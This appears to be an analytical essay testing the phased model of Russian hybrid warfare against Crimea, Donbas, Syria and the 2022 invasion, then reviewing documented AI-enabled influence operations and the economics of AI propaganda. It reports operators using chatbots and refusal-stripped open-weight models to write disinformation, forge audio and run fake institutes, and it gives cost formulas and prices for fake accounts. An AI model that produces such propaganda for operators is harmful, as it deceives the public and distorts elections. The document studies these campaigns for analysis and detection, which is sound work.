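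Crimea is the phased model's best case, although specialists disagree about the order of events. In Bērziņš's account, Russian troops blocked the Ukrainian bases before the psychological pressure on the garrisons began. Sokov says the Federal Security Service (FSB) first ran a political operation with propaganda, money and rallies, and the armed forces arrived after it had largely succeeded. The two accounts may be compatible, since Bērziņš describes soldiers and Sokov describes politics among civilians. If Sokov is right, Crimea follows Gerasimov's six stages fairly well, because open force came late and secured a success that other means had mostly won.

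But Russia tried the same methods elsewhere in Ukraine. Its security services supported unrest across the east and south, and Sokov says it succeeded only in Crimea and Donbas, the eastern region made up of Donetsk and Luhansk. In most other places, groups loyal to the new government, often paramilitaries, defeated it while the Ukrainian army was still in disarray. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as such events allow, because the sponsor and methods were much the same and the results differed by region. However, Crimea had a large ethnic Russian population and had received Russian subsidies for years, and Russian troops also moved in quickly. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of local sympathy from that of soldiers. The failures elsewhere do suggest that propaganda and paid agents were not enough on their own, even against a state that was slow to react.

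The conflict in Donbas followed the order of the phased model but contradicts its logic. Russia began with propaganda and protests, then recruited volunteers, trained local fighters and supported armed groups. When the Ukrainian army recovered and began to win, Russia fired artillery across the border and sent in disguised troops. According to Sokov, the defence ministry at first opposed this because it regarded the conflict as a civil war in another country.

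In Bērziņš's eight-phase model, the attacker moves to the next phase once the earlier ones have worked, but Russia escalated in Donbas because its earlier steps had not worked. An observer who looked only at the order of events would see pressure, then an armed opposition, then troops, and would wrongly conclude that Donbas fit the model.

The operation also lasted eight years with no end in sight, and Sokov suggests that its growing burden may have helped persuade Russia to attempt a short, decisive war in 2022. He thinks limited operations are generally less of a burden than full-scale war at any one time, but that the burden accumulates and leaving becomes harder the longer a state stays involved.

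### Syria

Russia spent four years on diplomacy in Syria before it sent its air force. From 2011 it used its Security Council veto to protect President Bashar al-Assad, supported a peace plan on condition that he stay in office during a transition, and stationed warships off the coast. In 2013, when the United States was close to attacking his government over chemical weapons, Russia proposed that Syria give them up, and Washington agreed. That was a diplomatic success, but it did not stop the opposition's advance.

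Russia's military intervention in Syria began in September 2015. By the Russian General Staff's figures, Assad controlled 10 per cent of the country at the start and 65 per cent in 2018. Russia needed ground troops as well as bombing to achieve this. Force kept Assad in power for several more years but did not make his government stable or popular. The government collapsed within days in December 2024, when the war in Ukraine was absorbing Russia's resources.

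In Gerasimov's 2013 article, open force comes at a late stage to secure final success, but in Syria Russia used it late to reverse a defeat. Sokov notes that the same had happened in Libya, where British and French aircraft rescued a stalled revolt. Gerasimov based his picture of modern war partly on Libya, so that picture may have been inaccurate even as a description of how the West fights.

Propaganda achieved very little in Syria. Sokov argues this was because most Syrians opposed Assad and "no amount of propaganda could change that". He concludes that information campaigns need a receptive audience and work better for overthrowing a government than for saving one. Syria alone is not enough evidence for this, but the regional differences within Ukraine in 2014 also suggest it.

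### The invasion of 2022

Sokov gives two conflicting accounts of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In his introduction he writes that the military force was abnormally large from the start and that political, informational and economic measures played only a minimal role. Later he describes a limited use of force, intended to complete a long campaign of economic, political and psychological pressure. Russia either did not seriously try the phased model in 2022, as the introduction implies, or tried it after years of preparation and Ukrainians fought anyway. Neither account supports the model, in which early pressure is supposed to lower the other side's morale.

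Force did not deliver a quick victory either. Russia had expected long-range precision weapons to be decisive, but Sokov finds that they fell short of that expectation throughout the war. The critics' claim is therefore too broad. Force succeeded where earlier measures had failed in Donbas and Syria, but a much larger force failed to replace the government in Kyiv in 2022.

The critics also made a mistake. In his Berlin Policy Journal article, written before the invasion, Galeotti argued against treating Russian disruption as a prelude to war and saw "no signs of further territorial ambition" in the Kremlin. People who believed in the doctrine had misread Gerasimov, but those who expected more troops to follow were right.

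Much of what Sokov reports about Russian thinking since then concerns weapons. By mid-2022 Russia was using nuclear threats to discourage Western governments from arming Ukraine. In 2024 Sergey Karaganov, a prominent hardline foreign policy expert, publicly called for limited use of nuclear weapons against NATO, and Sokov believes people inside the government had prompted the debate. The threats may have had some effect. Germany chose to support missile production in Ukraine and did not send its own Taurus cruise missiles. Sokov calls the effect measurable, but elsewhere he says the question remains open. He is more definite about public opinion, saying that sanctions and barriers against Russian media have radically reduced Russia's opportunities to influence politics in Europe and the United States.

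### Whether the model can survive the misreading

*The 'War' in Russia's 'Hybrid Warfare'* (Monaghan, 2016) records that some Western commentators called Gerasimov's article "prophetic" after Crimea. Defenders of the phased model can concede nearly everything the critics say about the article, because a misread text can still resemble what a state later does. Bērziņš, for example, rejects the label "Gerasimov doctrine" but finds the theory of new-generation war reflected in what Russia did in Ukraine. Sokov partly agrees, since he thinks Russia put key elements of the approach into practice.

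Kirillova goes further and treats the doctrine as real and as Gerasimov's own creation. Her summary includes bribing officials and planting armed groups, which belong to Bērziņš's eight phases and not to Gerasimov's six stages, so the two models have started to merge under one label.

She also offers better evidence for her side. In 2014 Andrey Bezrukov, a former spy who sat on the presidium of Russia's Council on Foreign and Defense Policy, openly recommended that Russia use such methods, which Gerasimov's article did not do. He wanted "armies of supporters" (including on social networks), agents inside rival countries, private military companies, and more attention to propaganda and hacking. But Bezrukov was writing from outside the General Staff, and in Kirillova's summary his ideas are a list of tools with no sequence for using them.

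The model's defenders need to test it against events that nobody used to build it. Bērziņš already knew what had happened in Crimea when he drew up his eight phases, so Crimea cannot independently confirm them. The intervention in Syria, the invasion of 2022 and most of the fighting in Donbas came later, and these cases fit the model worst.

The table separates what Russian authors wrote from what happened in Crimea, Donbas, Syria and the 2022 invasion.

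| Part of the phased model | Support in Russian writing | Support in events |
|---|---|---|
| Information pressure continues throughout a conflict | Strong: Gerasimov in 2013 and 2019; Chekinov and Bogdanov | Partial: little effect in Syria, and possibly a minimal role in 2022 |
| Non-military measures matter more than force | Gerasimov in 2013, mainly about the West; in 2019, only below the level of war | Weak: Crimea at most |
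| Open force comes late | Gerasimov in 2013 | Fair: Donbas and Syria; disputed in Crimea |
| Force completes a success that other measures have won | Gerasimov in 2013 | Crimea, on Sokov's account; the opposite in Donbas and Syria |
| The attacker moves on only when earlier phases have worked | None: Bērziņš inferred it | Crimea at most |
| Russia follows a fixed set of phases | None | None |

The idea that force comes late has some support in both columns, but it hardly distinguishes the model from ordinary escalation. The more valuable idea is that early non-military work reduces the force needed later or makes it unnecessary. Only Crimea offers much evidence for this, and few targets will resemble Crimea.

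Adding language models to the phased approach would mainly strengthen its propaganda, which achieved little in these conflicts unless the audience was already sympathetic. Sokov rates diplomacy and military power as Russia's strongest tools and its informational and cyber capabilities as moderate. He thinks its greatest liability is probably its weak economic tools, which more or better text would not strengthen.

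## What documented AI-enabled influence operations have done

Influence operators have had chatbots that write fluent propaganda since late 2022, and investigators have documented how they use them. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can read the prompts of the customers they ban. The rest comes from state agencies and university researchers, who have studied the published material. Five operations are documented well enough to show who was probably responsible, what the software did, what people still had to do and how widely the output spread. Three are Russian, one is Iranian and one is probably Israeli.

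Investigators often grade reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. As Dark Reading explains in *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a 1 means the material stayed within one community or platform, and a 6 means it led to a policy response, violence or some other concrete action. None of the five operations OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 scored above 2. The scale measures how far material spreads, and it takes experiments to establish whether the material changed anyone's opinion.

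### Two invented research institutes

The operation with the highest rating so far used AI for rather little of what it published. OpenAI calls it Dark Clark in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, released on 8 October 2026, after "Mia Clark", the invented head of a research platform called the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. It recruited local people who did their research in good faith, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their original work.

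The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unnamed superior, in which they discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire. In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, written for the news site CyberScoop, Johnson (2026) reports that these discussions persuaded OpenAI that the operators controlled the centre and were not merely watching it. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, but this was a minority of the work.

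OpenAI is fairly sure the operators were in Russia, because they wrote their prompts in Russian and used VPNs to hide their location. It has not named a sponsor. The best lead is that the operators asked about Politology, a reported successor to the influence business of the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more than about any other Russian organisation.

Some of the fakes reached a wide audience. A TikTok video claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and fake audio clips imitated the Ukrainian consul there insulting Ecuadorians. In May 2026, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

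In the operation that OpenAI rated highest, the operators said they had emailed schools in Peru, posing as Lima's education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Huo Jingnan's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (NPR, 2026) says that a Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation 5, its first at that level, because a politician had responded in public.

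That rating is less secure than it looks, because the claim that the email caused the event comes from the operators, who elsewhere took credit for things they had nothing to do with. The press reports confirm only the event and the politician's reaction. If the email did cause the event, it did so without persuading anyone, because the schools would have thought they were following an instruction. This resembles the second of Bērziņš's eight phases, where the attacker passes false orders through official channels. A competent forger could have done the same before language models existed.

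Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had exposed another false front, the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that operators who were very likely in Russia asked ChatGPT for social media posts, mostly in English, to promote the institute. They told the model to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel that attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government, and another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, France, Poland, Turkey and the United States.

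The institute's website listed scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong name. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The site's main original product was a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia over Western countries. A text on German politics called the country's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which suggests machine translation.

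Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that the institute had listed at least three current or former Council experts, none of whom had heard of it. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, she adds that Meta, acting on information from OpenAI, disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the operators had also tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. The summary at the top of her article credits ChatGPT with building the institute, which goes further than OpenAI's evidence that its models wrote posts advertising the website but none of the site's articles or country reports.

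It isn't clear who owns the institute. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not work out how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute rejects the accusation, saying in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post that it "operates in Israel, publishes original research and analytical materials". OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of 3, which means it was active on several platforms and there were some signs that real users picked up the material. Most posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

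### Seven invented journalists

AI contributed more to the Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed on the same day as Dark Clark. Operators who appeared to be in Iran invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write emails pitching the articles to editors. Antoniuk reports that almost 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, the first in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of the articles under four of the false names, according to NBC News, and later took down the author pages.

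OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm or its client. The label "Iranian" therefore describes where the operation seems to have been run from and does not identify who paid for it.

The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian, which hardly anyone liked or answered. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the commenting 2 and the articles 4. The same people used the same model for both, so the difference most likely came from the editors who accepted the articles and gave them an audience. Even so, the articles often drew little response from readers.

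Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given these operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have found this harder a few years ago. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to what Goldstein and colleagues forecast in 2023.

### Storm-1516 and its websites

Storm-1516 is investigators' name for a Russian operation that has spread invented stories in the West since 2023, many of them through CopyCop, a network of websites that look like news outlets. Its connection to the Russian state is better established than that of either false institute, because several governments and companies have investigated it separately. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab,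 reviews these attributions. Microsoft regards the operation as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's old "troll factory". The US Treasury has sanctioned a Moscow body, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 American election. Others see links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It is uncertain how these bodies divide the work.

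VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, analysed 77 of Storm-1516's operations up to March 2025. It concluded that their main aim was to discredit Ukraine's government, most likely so that Western countries would stop sending aid. The videos vary in quality, and some feature amateur actors. People also do much of the distribution. In Moldova, Alliance4Europe found websites filled with mass-generated AI text. It also found that real pro-Russian influencers and fan accounts for famous political figures passed the stories on to millions of followers.

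Output has grown. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 artificially generated videos in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. Some of the stories have reached powerful people. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of them.

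Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, worked out how the French part of the network made its articles. They compared 2,646 articles published on 84 of its websites between December 2024 and December 2025 with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. Then they used a language model to search the suspect articles for leaks, meaning scraps of the operator's instructions to the model that wrote them, or of that model's replies, published by mistake.

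They found leaks on 50 of the 84 sites. In 81 articles, the model's output included an assumed identity, typically an expert with more than 30 years of experience. In 42, the output switched into English. Another 115 included comments on the model's own work, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron. One article still contained a complete checklist of ten instructions, with the model's report on how it had met each. According to this report, the model had rewritten a source article in French, removed every reference to other media, condemned Macron, Ukraine's president and Ukraine's military leadership, and written favorably of Putin. For the instruction to dwell on France's economic problems, the report included a note that the original had not mentioned them and that the model had added some criticism anyway.

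Repeated text was a second sign of automation. Almost 10 per cent of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, against 2.5 per cent in the ordinary press. On the propaganda sites, 11 per cent of sentences contained a quotation, against 32 per cent in the press, as one would expect if the model was following the checklist's instruction to leave out other media. Icard and colleagues did not check their leak detector against human readers, so the counts are approximate, but even one checklist left in a published article is hard to explain unless a language model wrote the article.

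Leaks and repetition can show that a language model was at work, but they don't reveal which one. For that, Icard and colleagues used a rewriting test. It assumes that a model asked to rewrite a text will change less if the text already resembles its own output. They gave every article from both collections to seven small models with seven different prompts, and scored how much of the original survived:

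similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The score is based on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, and runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). Insikt Group, the research arm of the security firm Recorded Future, had already named three versions of Meta's Llama 3 as the likely source. If Insikt Group was right, those three should have changed the propaganda less than they changed the press articles.

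All three Llama versions showed the effect, but so did Mistral and a model built on it. The effect was strongest for Mistral, which nobody had suspected. Google's Gemma showed the reverse, and Qwen showed no clear difference. The test therefore supports Insikt Group's attribution but does not single out Llama, and Icard and colleagues accept that Mistral models may have been involved too. Two of the three Llama versions had also been modified to stop refusing requests. Both the Llama and Mistral families are open-weight, so no AI company could read these prompts or ban the people who wrote them.

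### A fake video during an air strike

In June 2025 one group of operators tried to coordinate an AI-enabled influence operation with military force. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), an investigation for the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes PRISONBREAK, its name for a network of more than 50 false accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts dated from 2023, but almost all of them were silent until January 2025. Linvill's team at Clemson found the first 37 accounts because they posted at the same hours, through the same uncommon software, with identical strings of hashtags.

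On 23 June, near the end of a twelve-day war, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18. At 12:05 one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video that seemed to show the prison entrance being hit. Several international news outlets republished it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake. From 12:36 the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go to the prison and free the inmates.

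Fittarelli and colleagues conclude that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, most likely ran the network. They reached this view by comparing possible explanations, and no document or confession confirms it. Their conclusion depends heavily on whether the operators knew about the strikes beforehand. The first video is weaker evidence of that than it seems, since 48 minutes had passed, which is enough time to generate a short clip. A second, more polished video followed within an hour of the last bomb, which is harder to explain without preparation.

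The call to free the prisoners drew no crowd. Most of the posts got almost no reaction, although one reached 46,000 views. In the days before, the network had asked Iranians to shout slogans against their leader from their balconies at eight each evening, and had posted videos that supposedly showed people doing it. At least some of the videos were manipulated.

### Political posts before and after generative AI

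Case studies show what a few operators did, but a comparison across years might reveal whether AI has changed influence operations in general. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) attempted one, using posts on Twitter, now X, from the same seven hours on the evening of a presidential debate in 2016 and again in 2024. The 2016 data were 1,063 posts by known Russian troll accounts, while the 2024 data were 132,923 posts from a general collection about the election. The study grouped posts on the same subject with software that compares meaning, then measured word overlap within each group by the Jaccard score, the number of words two posts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two.

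| Measure | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 59% | 93% |
| Retweets | 40% | 0.01% |
| Posts sharing a moment with another post, all subjects | 91% | 8% |
| Posts sharing a moment with another post, most synchronised subject group | 13% | 63% |
| Average word overlap within subject groups | 0.99 | 0.27 |

Cho and Yoon see a shift from copying messages to generating new ones around chosen stories, as Goldstein and colleagues predicted. They note that their results do not establish that AI caused the shift.

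The two sets of posts are also hard to compare, because the 2016 posts all come from an influence operation, while the 2024 posts come from anyone who wrote about the election. One of the largest 2024 groups concerned Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, a real event that a great many people and news outlets described in their own words, so we would expect low word overlap. The near-total absence of retweets may also reflect how the 2024 posts were collected.

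The fall in synchrony from 91 to 8 per cent is probably due to sampling. The 2024 collection contains about five posts for every second of the evening, and Cho and Yoon kept a random 1,063 of them to match 2016, which would separate most posts that had appeared in the same second. If those 1,063 had been spread over the seven hours by chance, about 4 per cent would still have shared a second with another post. The rise within subject groups compares a group of 15 posts with one of 616, and larger groups produce more coincidences. A fair comparison would need a known operation from 2024. Until someone makes that comparison, the leaked checklist is much better evidence of how AI has changed influence operations.

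### What AI companies can see

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. These are not a representative sample, because they include only operators who used ChatGPT and were caught. The Dark Clark operators gave themselves away partly by having a chatbot write reports on their work for their boss, and more careful operators may not appear in the record.

A Chinese case shows how much of an influence operation an AI company can miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes it under the heading "Cyber Special Operations". A user asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. CyberScoop reports that the user returned weeks later with prompts indicating that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. Documents the user uploaded described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts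 and the use of Chinese AI models. OpenAI learned of the operation, the largest in its reports, only because the user of a single account was careless.

Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI has described China-linked accounts that criticised American data centres, and others that were probably spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. It did not suggest that the accounts had moved public opinion, but thought them significant because they tested messages against AI infrastructure. That may well be right, but OpenAI has data centres to build and so has its own reasons to publicise such a campaign. It also grades the reach of the operations it exposes. It is hard to say which way any bias in those grades would run, because a high grade makes its investigators look vigilant and a low one makes its product look safe.

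The most serious distortion for the phased model is that a chatbot company sees only some of an operation's work. It sees people write, translate, plan and report, but not pay an official, arm a militia or negotiate with a general, unless they mention it. Gerasimov's first stage, covert origin, involves a lot of writing, while his fourth, crisis, is mostly fighting. Company disclosures would therefore overstate the first and miss much of the fourth even if every operation went through all six stages. A ban also ends the company's view of an operation, and sometimes the operation itself, before anyone can see what would have come next.

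Storm-1516 and PRISONBREAK are the two operations with the clearest timing, and outsiders documented both by starting from the published material. Two cases prove little, but they are a reason to doubt that AI-enabled campaigns are as detached from events as OpenAI's reports suggest.

### The operations on Gerasimov's six stages

Two more Russian operations help show whether campaigns advance. OpenAI first reported Stop News, which publishes propaganda under news-style brands, in October 2024 and rated it 3. A year later, OpenAI found that the main X account of Stop News's Africa brand had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets. The other operation involves Rybar, a Russian network known for its pro-war Telegram channel. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, users OpenAI tied to the network worked on a proposal for an election-interference team in Africa, with local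 agents and large public events, and sketched a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. The most ambitious concept had a budget of up to $600,000 a year.

The table matches each operation to Gerasimov's six stages based on what its operators did. The matches are approximate because his chart describes whole conflicts, and each operation is a single campaign.

| Operation | Closest of Gerasimov's six stages | Movement to another stage | Timing |
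|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia, Latin America) | 1, covert origin | None documented; joined protests already under way in Bolivia | Followed local events |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | 1, covert origin | None | No clear link to an event |
| Invented journalists (Iran) | 4, crisis | None | Began between two wars; output rose in the second |
| Storm-1516 (Russia) | 1 in Western countries; 4 as regards Ukraine | None; repeated in one country after another | Elections and other major events |
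| PRISONBREAK (probably Israel) | 1, then 4 | From silent accounts to wartime appeals; no uprising followed | An air strike, to within the hour |
| Stop News (Russia) | 1, covert origin | None in a year | No clear link to an event |
| Rybar's plans for Africa (Russia) | 1, with plans for 3 | Planned only | Some plans concerned elections |
| "Cyber Special Operations" (China) | None; it suppresses opposition, while stage 1 builds one | None | Continuous |

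Most of these operations did not advance to a later phase. Their operators repeated the same activity through more accounts, websites and channels, sometimes in another country. Rybar's users planned to go further, but a proposal written in a chatbot is not evidence that they gathered a crowd in Madagascar.

PRISONBREAK comes closest to following a sequence, but its order differs from the template's, which puts the covert network first. In Iran, the confrontation over the nuclear programme was many years old when the accounts were created, and the largest recent protests, in 2022 and 2023, had ended before the network became active. The bombing came last. Earlier networks may have gone undetected. But the failure at the prison also counts against the model's claim about causes, since a non-military measure was supposed to turn an attack into an uprising and had no visible effect.

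Storm-1516 reverses the phased model's order in Ukraine, its main target. Russia invaded in February 2022, and the operation appeared the following year to support a war that had failed to end quickly. It aimed to cut off the aid that kept Ukraine fighting. The Iranian articles also followed fighting. They began in July 2025, just after the twelve-day war, and increased after a new war with the United States started in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

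When Storm-1516 follows a timetable, it times its work to elections. The European Digital Media Observatory notes that Storm-1516 concentrated its work before the European and French votes of 2024 and the German vote of February 2025, and that at least 20 of its operations attacked or supported particular candidates or parties. In Gerasimov's chart, a change of leadership comes only in the fifth stage. Democratic elections offer a chance to change the leadership every few years, so an operator can try for that directly and skip the earlier stages. An electoral calendar would be a better guide than the chart to when the next campaign will reach France.

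Storm-1516 also suggests that covert networks may already be too common to serve as an early warning of an invasion. It has been active in the United States, France, Germany, Hungary, Moldova and Armenia, and Russia has not subsequently invaded any of them.

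## Whether AI makes it cheaper to change opinions

The phased model is supposed to make war cheaper because a state that can frighten, bribe or persuade its opponent needs fewer soldiers, as Crimea seemed to show. AI makes messages cheaper, which is a much smaller benefit. Being able to write propaganda for almost nothing doesn't mean a state can also win for almost nothing.

Suppose a war would cost $10 billion and the propaganda before it $20 million. If AI halves the propaganda bill, the state saves $10 million, about 0.1 per cent of the total. If the propaganda persuades enough enemy soldiers to stay in their barracks that the state needs a tenth less force, the state saves $1 billion. The larger saving depends on how the propaganda affects the soldiers, which a lower price does not change. In Syria, propaganda would probably have failed even if it had been free, because most people opposed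 the government that Russia was defending.

Cheaper messages could still make a war cheaper if a shortage of messages limited earlier campaigns. Ten times as much propaganda might then persuade many more people. Experiments can only partly test this, because they measure opinions and small actions rather than surrenders. But text that fails to change opinions about tax is unlikely to persuade soldiers to surrender.

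### The cost of one changed opinion

An operator who wants to compare campaigns can divide what each one costs by the change it leaves behind:

cost per lasting change = (content + delivery + account replacement) ÷ (people reached × average effect × share that lasts)

- Content is the money spent on writing, translating, making images and checking the results. AI lowers this cost the most.
- Delivery is the cost of getting material in front of people and, in a conversation, of replying to them. AI can do the replying, but someone still has to attract the audience.
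- Account replacement is the cost of new false accounts when platforms ban the old ones. AI can help to run accounts, but it doesn't supply the phone numbers needed to open them.
- People reached means different people who notice the material, which is usually far fewer than the number of views.
- Average effect is the persuasion effect, the difference in opinion or behaviour between people exposed to a message and a comparison group. An effect of 5 percentage points enters the formula as 0.05. AI helps here if it raises the effect.
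- The share that lasts is the fraction of the effect that remains on the day that matters, such as election day.

If a campaign spends $100,000 to reach 100,000 people, raises support by 5 percentage points and keeps 40 per cent of that effect, it ends with 2,000 additional supporters at $50 each. This calculation works only when the outcome is yes or no. Many experiments instead ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and a 5-point effect on that scale could mean that everyone moved slightly and nobody changed sides. The formula would then give the cost of a point of agreement rather than the cost of an additional supporter.

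The terms in the denominator multiply one another, so even free content achieves nothing if nobody notices it or if its effect disappears before the election.

### Cheaper content

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the cost of writing a post. He took wages and workloads from press reports on Russian "troll factories", where staff earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. Averaged over those ranges, a post written by a person cost about 44 cents. A post written by a model cost about 1 cent at 2023 prices.

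Most operators at the time still needed someone to check the model's work, so Musser also priced a team of people and machines:

cost per usable post = (cost of reviewing a draft + cost of generating it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

If a worker reviews AI drafts five times as fast as he writes posts, each review costs about 9 cents. Generating a draft costs another 1 cent, so if half the drafts are usable, a usable post costs about 20 cents, of which 18 are wages. That is less than half the price of a post written by a person. An operator who trusts the model enough to skip the review pays only the 1 cent per draft. Musser found that a model could save money even if only about a quarter of its drafts were usable, and that a very reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70 per cent.

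Musser deliberately left out accounts and distribution, which he thought might cost some operations more than writing. If content made up, say, a fifth of a budget, a 70 per cent saving on content would cut the whole budget by 14 per cent.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real operation as it adopted AI. The operation, DC Weekly, belonged to a Russian network and posed as an American news site with invented journalists. Until 20 September 2023 it copied articles from sites such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and changed little except the name of the source. After that its operators used a language model to rewrite articles, and one of the first rewritten articles revealed the change by crediting OpenAI's GPT-3.

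Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers then tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it in a survey experiment with 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

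This is good evidence that AI did not make the propaganda worse, but weaker evidence that it saved money. Nobody outside the operation knows what it spent, and before the switch it was stealing its articles, which costs even less than running a model. Output had also dropped in the two months before the switch, and Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time. The model may have helped mainly by giving the operators more source material to choose from, since they could use it to add their slant to ordinary news reports.

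Most of the articles were there to make DC Weekly look like a newspaper, so that it could carry a dozen or so invented stories about Ukrainian corruption. The study did not measure how many people read the other articles, so it cannot show whether 2.4 times the output reached any more readers.

### The price of accounts and attention

Replacing banned accounts was already cheap. Most platforms check a new user by sending a code to a phone, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of a verification in the year to July 2025 was 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and identity rules are stricter. The price for WhatsApp accounts averaged about a dollar worldwide and rose by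 an average of 15 per cent in the month before a national election.

Some of these purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts worked with one large provider and more than 90 per cent with another. Platforms also remove some accounts later. In a 2024 test by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, X removed half of the identified fake accounts. At the lower success rate, and with half of the accounts removed, each surviving American account costs $0.26 ÷ (0.21 × 0.5), or about $2.50. A thousand would cost about $2,500, which is little for a state. The Jerusalem Post quotes Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, calling the costs "absolutely trivial". These costs don't include rebuilding a banned account's followers and history, which takes longer than replacing the account.

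The same market also sells fake views. About ten euros buys 90,000 of them for a typical post, according to the University of Cambridge, so an operator who counts views as people reached will greatly underestimate the cost of each changed opinion.

Real attention costs much more, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured its price directly in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 Americans. In one, a chatbot argued to one group that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. In the other experiment, which covered three issues, a chatbot did no better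 than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

Chen and colleagues then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of the model. The model accounted for 5 cents of that, or just over 1 per cent. Offering people a dollar for a conversation brought the cost down to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, brought it down to $2.39.

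Dividing by the 5-point lasting effect gives a cost of $48 to $74 for each additional supporter. Chen and colleagues put the equivalent figure for YouTube advertisements at $100, which makes chatbots look cheaper. But they assumed that real-world conversations would work as well as those in the survey, while advertisements would keep only 1 per cent of their survey effect. The 1 per cent was the lowest guess among 12 specialists they consulted; the median was 14 per cent.

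| Share of the survey effect that survives in the real world | YouTube advertisement, per supporter | Chatbot conversation, per supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–530 |

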